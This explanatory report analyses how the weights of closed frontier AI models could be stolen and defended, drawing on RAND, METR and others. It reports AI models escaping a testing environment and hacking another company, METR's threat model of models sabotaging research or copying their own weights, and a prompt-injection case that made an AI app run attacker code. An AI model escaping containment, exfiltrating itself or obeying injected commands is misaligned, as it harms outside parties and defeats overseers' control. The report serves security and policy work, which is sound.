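# Security of Closed Frontier AI Models Before and After Deployment

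## What is there to protect in a closed model, and what does deployment change?

A closed frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, at or near the best capability of its time, that outsiders can use only through an interface its developer controls. Examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. The developer keeps the model's weights private and sells use of the model through a chat product or an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive outputs. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. Developers of open models, such as Meta with Llama 3.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with V3, publish the weights for anyone to download, so there is no point in guarding any particular copy.

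A model is also different from the system a customer uses. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, defines the model as the trained artefact, meaning the network's architecture and weights. The system is the model combined with a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting to use it in. A customer who gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions has learned something about the system but has not obtained the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the system's filters or monitoring.

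### What an attacker could take

The weights are the most obvious thing to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they combine every expensive input to training: computing power, data and technique. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs hardware to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

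An open model gives a fair idea of the hardware needed to run a closed one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end AI chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a criminal syndicate or a state easily could.

Once the model runs on someone else's machines, the developer's defences mostly stop mattering. Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind the RAND study, explained in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that nobody monitors the thief's requests and a little further training can remove the guardrails the developer trained in. When the interviewer objected that a stolen model soon falls behind the next generation, Nevo accepted that this matters for economic competition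 between countries, though even there a theft might bring years of advantage. It hardly matters to somebody who wants to do something terrible with a model that is already good enough.

Developers also hold checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at various points in training. Some are "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety training that makes the public version refuse dangerous requests, so a thief who took one would not have to remove that training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept such variants of its Claude Mythos Preview model and used one in a trial of how much the model could help people with virology.

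Algorithmic insights are a different sort of asset from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival that steals a training method can use it to improve every model it trains from then on, though it must still train a model before it has anything to run. Stolen weights would give it one working model immediately.

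Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained the method before publication could have made each later model more usable. But a thief needs chips, data and engineers to exploit it, or a buyer who has them.

The remaining secrets are worth less alone, though they make other attacks easier:

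- **Training data**, together with the records of how the developer selected and filtered it, helps a rival rebuild the model's abilities. It also helps a saboteur work out where to plant poisoned examples.
- **Evaluation results** tell an attacker what the model can do and which attacks have already got past its defences. Full test transcripts may contain hazardous material themselves, such as details about particular pathogens.
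- **System prompts and filters** are the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's request and the separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Someone who knows their wording and thresholds can write requests that slip past them.

### From internal use to general release

A model can pass through four stages. In development and internal use, the developer trains the model and its staff and software use it, but it is not on sale. In outside testing, third-party evaluators (organisations separate from the developer) examine its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Restricted release opens the model to a chosen group of organisations or vetted users. General release opens it to any customer who accepts the terms.

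The time spent in the first two stages varies widely. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. For GPT-5 they could document only three weeks, but that is how long METR, an outside evaluator, had access, so OpenAI's own use may have begun earlier. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, for a small set of cybersecurity partners. At that point it had no plan to sell the model generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

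Some models may never be released. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model stronger than its Claude Mythos 5. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release at all.

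Companies also have a commercial reason to hold models back. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager who called the company's Astra model probably its biggest competitive advantage at a time when it was not generally available to outsiders. Delaney and colleagues expect this reluctance to widen the gap between internal and public models, which would make the internal ones more attractive to steal.

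*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public cannot measure the risks of internal use unless developers report more about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that internal use affects everything later released to the public, because companies use their best systems to build the next ones. They also find the line between "research" and "deployment" so unclear that a system in daily operational use can pass for research.

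The line between "before deployment" and "after deployment" is not always clear. Pre-deployment normally means the time before customers can use a model, which covers internal use and outside testing. But on 7 April 2026, Mythos Preview was deployed only for Anthropic's partners. Solaiman and colleagues treat release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, and they separate it from access, which is about who can actually use what a developer has made available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among a developer's options.

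Each stage also adds people who can access the model and rarely removes any. After a model goes on general sale, its developer's staff still use it, sometimes with fewer filters than customers get, and Delaney and colleagues count this as internal use too. Evaluators may also continue testing it.

### How deep access goes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels for outside evaluators, based on how much they can see or change. Hurel and colleagues adopted these levels.

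At AL1, or black-box access, a person sends requests to the model and reads its responses. An evaluator who asks a model a thousand questions about explosives and counts the refusals is working at this level.

AL2, or grey-box access, lets an evaluator see or alter some of the model's internals. The evaluator might see the output's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token and allow a finer estimate of its abilities than counting answers does. Someone can also use log-probabilities to work out parts of the hidden architecture.

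AL3, or white-box access, is full access to a model's internals. In Hurel and colleagues' version, this includes the weights, architecture and training data. An evaluator at this level can trace the activations (the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer) and look for signs of a capability that never appears in the answers.

These levels do not exactly match the distinction between insiders and outsiders. Charnock and colleagues class query-only access to a helpful-only variant as black-box, yet ordinary customers don't get that variant. Some paying customers have also had a form of grey-box access, because they could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o (train it further on their own data) through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

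Shallow access also carries risks. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each type of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated querying alone as high risk for jailbreaks (inputs that make an unchanged model ignore its safety training) and medium risk for model theft, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs (distillation). They rated permission to read the model's internals as high risk for theft, and permission to write to them as high risk for tampering. The ratings are expert judgement, and they call them indicative.

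### Who might attack

Security that stops an amateur may not slow down an intelligence service, so RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes a single operation and the resources available to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same grades unchanged.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
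| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4 | 100, across cyber, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
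| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

An insider at OC3 has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems. RAND put the two together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures differ. OC4 operations are less unusual than they may seem, since the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 a year. The budgets leave out what a state has already built, so an agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws can spend very little on its next break-in. RAND pairs each grade with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it.

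The definitions date from 2024 and measure attackers in people, weeks and dollars, and AI is making those measures less reliable. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations and reaches the conclusion in its title. It also calls for tougher tests, with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Still, a lone attacker with a good agent may now belong at least one grade higher than the table would place them.

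### Few people with deep access, many with shallow

Before release, few people can access a model, but some of them have full access. Nevo gave the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 percent. With ten employees, the chance of a leak drops to about 18 percent. The 98 percent figure is made up for illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, but it shows why the number of people with access matters so much.

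Insiders now include AI models as well as people. Liberty quotes OpenAI's own figures, according to which the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to codebases and training infrastructure, and sometimes to the weights.

After general release, by contrast, anyone who accepts the terms can query the model, but almost none of them can see inside it. The developer can also correct some mistakes by tightening a filter, retraining the model, cutting off a customer or withdrawing the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights. The whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to call the copies back.

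Delaney and colleagues judge that stealing the weights of an internal model is likely no easier than stealing those of a publicly sold model, and possibly harder. Theft may therefore not be a greater danger before release, even if misuse is a greater danger afterwards. For each risk, we need to know whether it grows with the depth of access or with the number of people who have it, and whether a control that works on a few hundred insiders still works once millions of strangers can send requests.

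## How can the weights be stolen, and does release make theft easier?

Developers keep many copies of a model's weights, and each could be stolen. RAND names five environments where a developer has to protect the weights: training, research on trained models, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself. A model reaches these environments in roughly that order, but it usually stays in the earlier ones too, because staff keep using and modifying it after it goes on sale.

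### Where the copies sit

During training, the weights are in the memory of the training cluster and in the checkpoints it saves so that a run can resume after a crash. A frontier model takes up terabytes, going by the GPT-4 estimates RAND cites. A run that saved a hundred checkpoints of two terabytes each would leave 200 terabytes on disk until someone deleted them. Researchers also load trained versions onto other machines to fine-tune and test them. RAND worries most here about copies the security team doesn't know of, such as old checkpoints, backups, or a temporary copy a researcher forgot to delete.

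Internal use adds servers that run the finished model for staff and the company's own software. Most of these users need only the model's answers. RAND points out that few uses require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put a restrictive interface between people and the files. Restricting researchers this way is harder because they need to change the model as well as query it.

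Outside evaluators can test a model without receiving a copy of its weights, by sending requests through an API to servers the developer runs. OpenAI described this arrangement in an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, saying that third parties reached its most capable models through the API while the weights stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. White-box testing is more awkward, because the evaluator must either work on the developer's machines or receive a copy. Even evaluators without a copy can create a risk of theft. RAND notes that outside auditors, like employees, may have privileged access to internal networks, and an attacker who took over their accounts could continue the attack from there.

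Selling access to the model multiplies the copies of its weights, because every group of chips that answers requests has to hold them in memory. If each copy occupies eight chips, the minimum for the largest Llama 3.1 model, a service running on 80,000 chips holds 10,000 copies at once. Some of those chips may be in a cloud partner's data centres, maintained by the partner's technicians. Customers also expect the service to be online all the time, which, according to RAND, limits how far a developer can isolate the machines.

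Some copies of the models now run in the customer's own building. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini 2.5 Pro the first proprietary frontier model offered for on-premises use, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models. Google sells it as a package of hardware and software, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* page lists as available in 25 countries. One version is air-gapped, meaning that it never connects to Google or the public internet, and Google's console doesn't show how much these customers use the service. Customers can buy the Nvidia servers through Google or from their usual suppliers. Google Cloud advertises the servers with confidential computing, which uses hardware-isolated areas called trusted execution environments that are meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator.

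A third company can also host the model for the developer's customers. In April 2026 the cloud provider Cirrascale began offering Gemini from its own data centres, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Cirrascale sells both connected and air-gapped versions and does the tuning and maintenance itself. A bank that uses this service relies on Google's model, a hardware maker's servers and Cirrascale's staff.

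OpenAI has made at least one delivery of this kind, to the American government. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories share. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the o3 model there in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reproduces the passage. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network by August 2025. Few sites in the world are better guarded, but the weights were no longer solely in OpenAI's custody.

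### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. It included a method if evidence showed attackers had used it against some digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
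|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws, known or unknown, to run commands on the target's machines |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of passwords and keys, guesses them or finds them exposed |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaks the encryption or login system itself |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a neglected copy or a forgotten login route |
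| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, gets the model to run code, or works from its outputs |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crosses an air gap, reads signals that hardware gives off, or taps a line |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines, by anything from a planted USB stick to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Comes in through equipment, software or vendors that the target relies on |
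| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or extorts staff, places a candidate in a job, or puts pressure on the organisation |

Two of the AI-specific methods, model extraction and distillation, use a model's answers and don't require access to the stored weights. The other 36 methods are ways to access the weight files or get them out.

A real theft would probably chain several of these together, as the breach of the password-manager company LastPass did. The attackers first exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, which a patch released more than two years earlier would have fixed. They then installed a keylogger, which records what a person types, and captured the employee's password. This let them open sensitive company material without breaking LastPass's encryption. A thief after model weights could take the same route through a researcher's home computer, but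 would then have to move terabytes out unnoticed. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection if nothing limits the flow.

For each vector, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates how likely a single operation by each grade of attacker is to succeed. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table below shows one vector from each of four categories. The scores are RAND's, but the last column is an inference from where copies of the weights are located, because RAND did not score the stages separately.

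| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Where it is easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Development and internal use |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Development and internal use |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | General release |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Customers' premises after release |

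People make copies of the weights during development, and neglected copies accumulate. RAND estimates a better than 80 percent chance that a leading state's operation could make use of one, and a 20 to 40 percent chance that even an amateur could. Its precedents come from outside AI. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick containing details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen in the street. Terabytes of weights would need a larger device, such as a portable hard drive.

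RAND's feasibility score for bribery rises from 1 for a lone professional hacker to 4 for a crime syndicate. Bribery is easiest during development, when researchers and engineers can read the weights directly. A bribed customer can hand over only API access. After release, technicians at partner data centres also become worth bribing, though physical access to a server doesn't necessarily let someone read its memory. Getting a spy hired is much harder than bribing an insider, and RAND scores it 1 for every attacker below OC4.

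In prompt-triggered code execution, an attacker writes a prompt that gets a model that can run code to carry out the attacker's commands. An attacker used this method on MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn maths questions into Python code, and gained access to its environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords. General release makes the attack easiest because anyone can send a prompt, and it is the only one of these four methods for which RAND gives a lone professional about an even chance of success. But RAND's score counts any step that helps towards theft, and a well-built service runs customers' code on a different machine from the one that holds the weights. The same attack could do more damage during internal use, because an AI agent that reads a malicious web page while working inside the developer's network would run the attacker's commands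 there. Far fewer attackers can arrange this, but those who do start much closer to the weights.

Breaking into protected hardware matters most on a customer's site, where the developer's guards and cameras are absent and security depends mostly on the protection built into the machine. RAND assumed this protection was in place when it scored the method, and it gave a score of 1 to every grade of attacker up to OC3. A hospital running Gemini on its own servers is therefore unlikely to steal the weights this way. A state running a top-priority operation has an estimated 40 to 60 percent chance of success, and it might own the server room or get into someone else's.

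An air gap does not fully isolate a network. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET that found 17 malware families over 15 years designed to cross air gaps using USB devices, all apparently built by states. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated accidentally communicated with the outside about 300 times a year. Still, RAND gives even OC4 operations a score of only 2 against air-gapped networks, and OC5 operations a 4.

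All these scores assume a target with only basic security, equivalent to SL1, so they should overstate an attacker's chances against a developer that has invested more in security. They also describe single attempts. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attacker can try five times against unrelated weaknesses, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. Each additional step that an attack requires lowers its chance of success, so an attack with four steps that each work 70 percent of the time succeeds only 24 percent of the time.

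RAND's estimates are more reliable for some categories of attack than for others. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical attacks, supply chains and spies. On the AI-specific methods, they agreed mainly that the answers were unknown. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. The estimates are now more than two years old, and AI agents have since made hacking easier for novices.

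Nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every grade up to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state grades, though RAND counts eight in its text. They include reading the signals that hardware gives off, placing a candidate in a job, and staging an armed break-in. A company that plans only for criminals can ignore all nine, but doing so would be a serious mistake if states want its model.

### Danger before anyone can buy the model

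In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful model can harm people who have never used it, even while it is still inside the company. METR was disagreeing with most of the safety policies that AI companies published in 2023 and 2024, which treated public release as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. It accepted that testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk is to the user.

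METR described three ways a model could lead to harm. Someone could steal the weights or the training secrets and use them to do harm. An employee could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model, working as an agent, could pursue goals nobody intended. It might sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's hardware, possibly during training, before any tests scheduled for the end of training.

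METR's most important point about theft, made in a footnote, is that once a developer has trained a model, someone can steal the weights even if nobody ever runs the model again. The developer can stop misuse by customers by taking the model off the API, and misuse by employees by ending internal use, but neither step prevents theft. Deleting every copy of the weights would, but a company that has just spent heavily on training has little reason to do that.

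METR wanted developers to keep running pre-deployment tests, which can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers. It also wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and secure the weights before building anything more powerful. It compared this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before deployment.

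The case for worrying about internal use has since grown stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies the victim as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reports escapes from internal testing at Anthropic as well. The attack on Hugging Face shows that models can escape an environment meant to contain them and harm outsiders, but it doesn't show that a model can steal its own weights. To do that, a model would also need permission to read the weights, or a way to bypass the access controls, and somewhere to store several terabytes.

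Employee misuse is harder to judge, because a company that found a case would have little reason to publicise it. Securing the weights against theft does not prevent this misuse, because an employee can use an internal model to plan a crime without copying them. The company has to monitor what its employees ask the model to do, as METR recommended.

### Does serving the model make theft easier?

The obvious objection to METR is that release makes theft easier, so public deployment might seem the right moment to worry about after all. Before release, the copies of the weights are on machines the developer controls, or that one close partner runs for it. Afterwards, there may be thousands of copies in many buildings, with requests from strangers arriving every second.

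The number of copies is a poor guide to the risk, though. Servers with the same software and settings share the same flaws, so ten thousand of them don't give a thief ten thousand independent chances. If the design is sound, another thousand servers add little risk. Serving machines are also easier to lock down than a research cluster, where people try something new every day. They load one finished model and answer requests, and no one needs to open the file.

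A developer takes on more risk by handing its weights to another operator than by doubling the number of servers in its own data centre. A cloud partner, a company like Cirrascale and a customer with an air-gapped rack each have their own staff and suppliers, and each can make its own mistakes. If five separately run sites each had a 2 percent chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose a copy would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. The 2 percent is invented for illustration, and the calculation ignores any weaknesses the sites share.

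Large cloud companies make mistakes too. RAND reports that in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, several times the size of a frontier model, because an access token gave permission to more than its creator intended. The data included passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

A model also spends longer deployed than in the laboratory, so attackers who fail at first have more time to try again. Even GPT-4's six months of internal use were short compared with the years a successful product may stay on servers.

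Release makes theft easier in that it adds routes to the weights and closes none of the old ones, unless the developer tightens its security at the same time. This is consistent with METR's claim that the risk begins when the weights exist, since the risk can still grow afterwards. The research environment may well remain the best place to attack, because a stray checkpoint or a bribed engineer is most useful there. Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one. That looks reasonable for a developer that guards its research clusters as carefully as its servers, but it is probably wrong for one that leaves security until launch week.

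### What an unreleased model is worth to a thief

Anyone can pay to use a model that is already on sale, but a thief who has the weights can also run it without filters or records, use it in countries the developer refuses to serve, retrain it, and study its internals. Theft might be worthwhile for an intelligence agency that doesn't want an American company to see its questions, but it is hardly worth it for a fraudster who wants help writing emails and can get a customer account for a few dollars.

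A stolen unreleased model provides all of that, plus abilities that nobody outside the company can get. The advantage lasts until the developer releases the model or a competitor matches it. GPT-4, for example, would have been very valuable to a thief six months before its launch. A model three weeks from launch is worth much less, because a theft that takes months to plan may not succeed until after the release.

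That reasoning changes for models that a developer withholds because they are dangerous. A thief could have expected the advantage from stealing Claude Mythos Preview to last, because Anthropic had no plan for general release. A hostile agency would also want the model for the same hacking ability that made Anthropic cautious. Withholding a model keeps it away from ordinary criminals but makes it more valuable to the most capable attackers.

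OpenAI has also singled out unreleased weights. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* quotes the company as calling them "paramount to protect" because they are core intellectual property. This commercial reason applies even to a harmless model. A competitor that obtained the weights before launch could measure exactly what the model can do and perhaps learn something about how OpenAI built it.

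Secrecy offsets some of this. METR concedes in another footnote that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, because people can't target what they don't know about. But the protection is weak, because anyone can guess that a leading developer has a better model than those it has released, and staff who use it every day will talk about it.

Helpful-only variants are more useful to a thief than the public version, but how much more depends on the thief. Removing the safety training from a stolen public version takes some skill, some examples and some computing time. That would be little extra work for a state but a real obstacle for a small group that wanted a weapon and had no machine-learning engineer, though such a group would also struggle to steal terabytes from a guarded network. The worrying case is a disgruntled insider who can reach the helpful-only files and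 passes them to people who could not have made them. These variants exist mainly for research and testing, so the risk of one being stolen comes mostly from that work, whatever the developer does with the public model.

Checkpoints become more valuable to a thief towards the end of a training run, when the model's abilities are nearly complete and safety training may not have started. An early checkpoint is a poor model, and the thief would need a frontier developer's computing power to finish training it.

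### The weights that have got out

In 2024, RAND counted one, arguably two, cases of a leading model leaking irretrievably, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta meant the LLaMA files only for approved researchers, but they were circulating online by early March 2023. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online without the company's permission. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak at the end of that month, and the company traced it to an early-access customer.

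In both cases, the developer gave the weights to outsiders it trusted, and the files then spread further than it had agreed to. Nobody broke into the developer's systems. Both losses happened during restricted release, so neither model was fully closed in the sense used here. An evaluator or early customer with only API access can't leak the weights this way, because they have no file to pass on.

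The on-premises sales of 2026 bring back part of the earlier risk, because Google's customers have Gemini's weights in their buildings, just as the researchers who received LLaMA from Meta had its weights on their computers. But LLaMA arrived as ordinary files, whereas trusted execution environments are supposed to prevent the owner of a Gemini server from reading the weights on it.

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies in September of distilling capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation uses the models' outputs, so it does not require breaking into a data centre.

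The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and the models most worth stealing are newer than that.

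## Which defences keep the weights in place, and do they survive wide release?

No developer can defend against every attacker at once, so each has to decide which ones it wants to stop. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are a way to make that decision, and RAND and its experts listed security measures for each level. The lists are cumulative, so an SL4 developer has also taken every measure listed for SL1 to SL3.

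| Level | Whom it should stop | Main additions for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, the cloud provider's ordinary guards and locks |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights on servers only and never on laptops, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, restricted software for using the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
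| SL4 | Most state operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, special hardware for outside connections, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who goes near the weights, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The layers matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose each layer has a 20 percent chance of failing against a particular attacker. If the layers fail independently, two both fail 4 percent of the time, four all fail 0.16 percent of the time, and eight all fail about once in 390,000 attempts. The layers are not independent if the same administrator runs all eight, because a thief could then get through them all by bribing that person.

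RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer encrypts its weights well but forgets to protect one backup, an attacker could steal them from that backup.

### How secure are developers now?

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group that wants American AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5. In a May 2025 talk (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*), she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were well behind. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 rules out.

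About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3. If both estimates are right, the companies made some progress, but a state that made a serious effort could still expect to steal their weights. Neither estimate is an audit, and an outsider would find it hard to make a much better one. Anthropic, for example, publishes its security goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* but removes some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections.

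Anthropic has its own scale, and its level numbers don't quite match RAND's. It adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls and reports that 5.2 percent of employees work in security and related jobs. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

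That last exclusion is important because RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and an engineer who already works with the weights is the insider most able to steal them. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. Anthropic has controls that make theft harder for such an engineer, but it doesn't promise that they are enough.

Since then Anthropic has gone further in some respects. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts its practice of letting only approved programs run on company devices as an SL4 measure, and its limits on outgoing data as progress towards one. It found that the company enforced those limits in the network, whereas SL4 requires them in hardware. According to a commentary by rud.is (2026) on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

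### Fewer copies, fewer people and a second approval

The simplest way to protect the weights is to make fewer copies of them. RAND treats moving the copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for most other controls, because a developer can't protect copies it doesn't know about.

Experts disagree much more about how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. In Nevo's illustration, cutting the number from 50 to ten made a leak much less likely, which supports the stricter view.

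Requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk further. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

We can extend Nevo's example, in which any one person has a 2 percent chance of leaking, to estimate how much this might help. If a theft needs two disloyal people, a group of 50 has about a 26 percent chance of containing at least two, and a group of ten has about a 1.6 percent chance. The actual risk could be lower, because the two would still have to find each other, or higher, because a loyal colleague might approve a bad request out of habit or a hacker might take over an engineer's computer and wait for a legitimate approval.

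General release increases the number of copies of the weights, but the number of people with access can stay low because software loads the weights onto the serving chips.

After release, two-person approval has to cover changes to the software that loads the weights, because no human can approve thousands of automatic loads a day. Someone who could quietly change that software could make it send the weights elsewhere. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to code that touches the weights or the security systems, and extra reviews of some changes. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves engineers time, but it means an AI system helps check the software that guards AI models, which is a reason to keep people reviewing the sensitive files.

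When a partner hosts the model, the developer depends on the partner for these defences. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and protection against insiders.

Restricting who may use a model doesn't necessarily limit how widely its weights are copied. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation and sells Claude Fable 5 generally, but rud.is reports that the two have identical weights. Fable 5 just has more filters around it. So a thief who stole the weights from a server running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5.

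### Using the weights without reading them

From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that everyone who works with the weights go through a restrictive interface. Its software should offer a few simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature could introduce a flaw.

For higher levels, RAND recommends developing something like a hardware security module, a device banks use to hold cryptographic keys. The device signs transactions on request without releasing the key. A version for AI would hold the weights, accept a prompt and return an answer. It could also accept training examples and update the weights internally.

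An interface that lets people use the model without copying the weights would settle much of the argument over headcount, since 500 people who can only send prompts are less dangerous than 50 who can copy the file. Researchers who study the network's internals are still hard to accommodate, because they need to record large amounts of intermediate data, and someone with enough of it could reconstruct parts of the weights. The interface therefore has to limit recording as well, which hinders the research.

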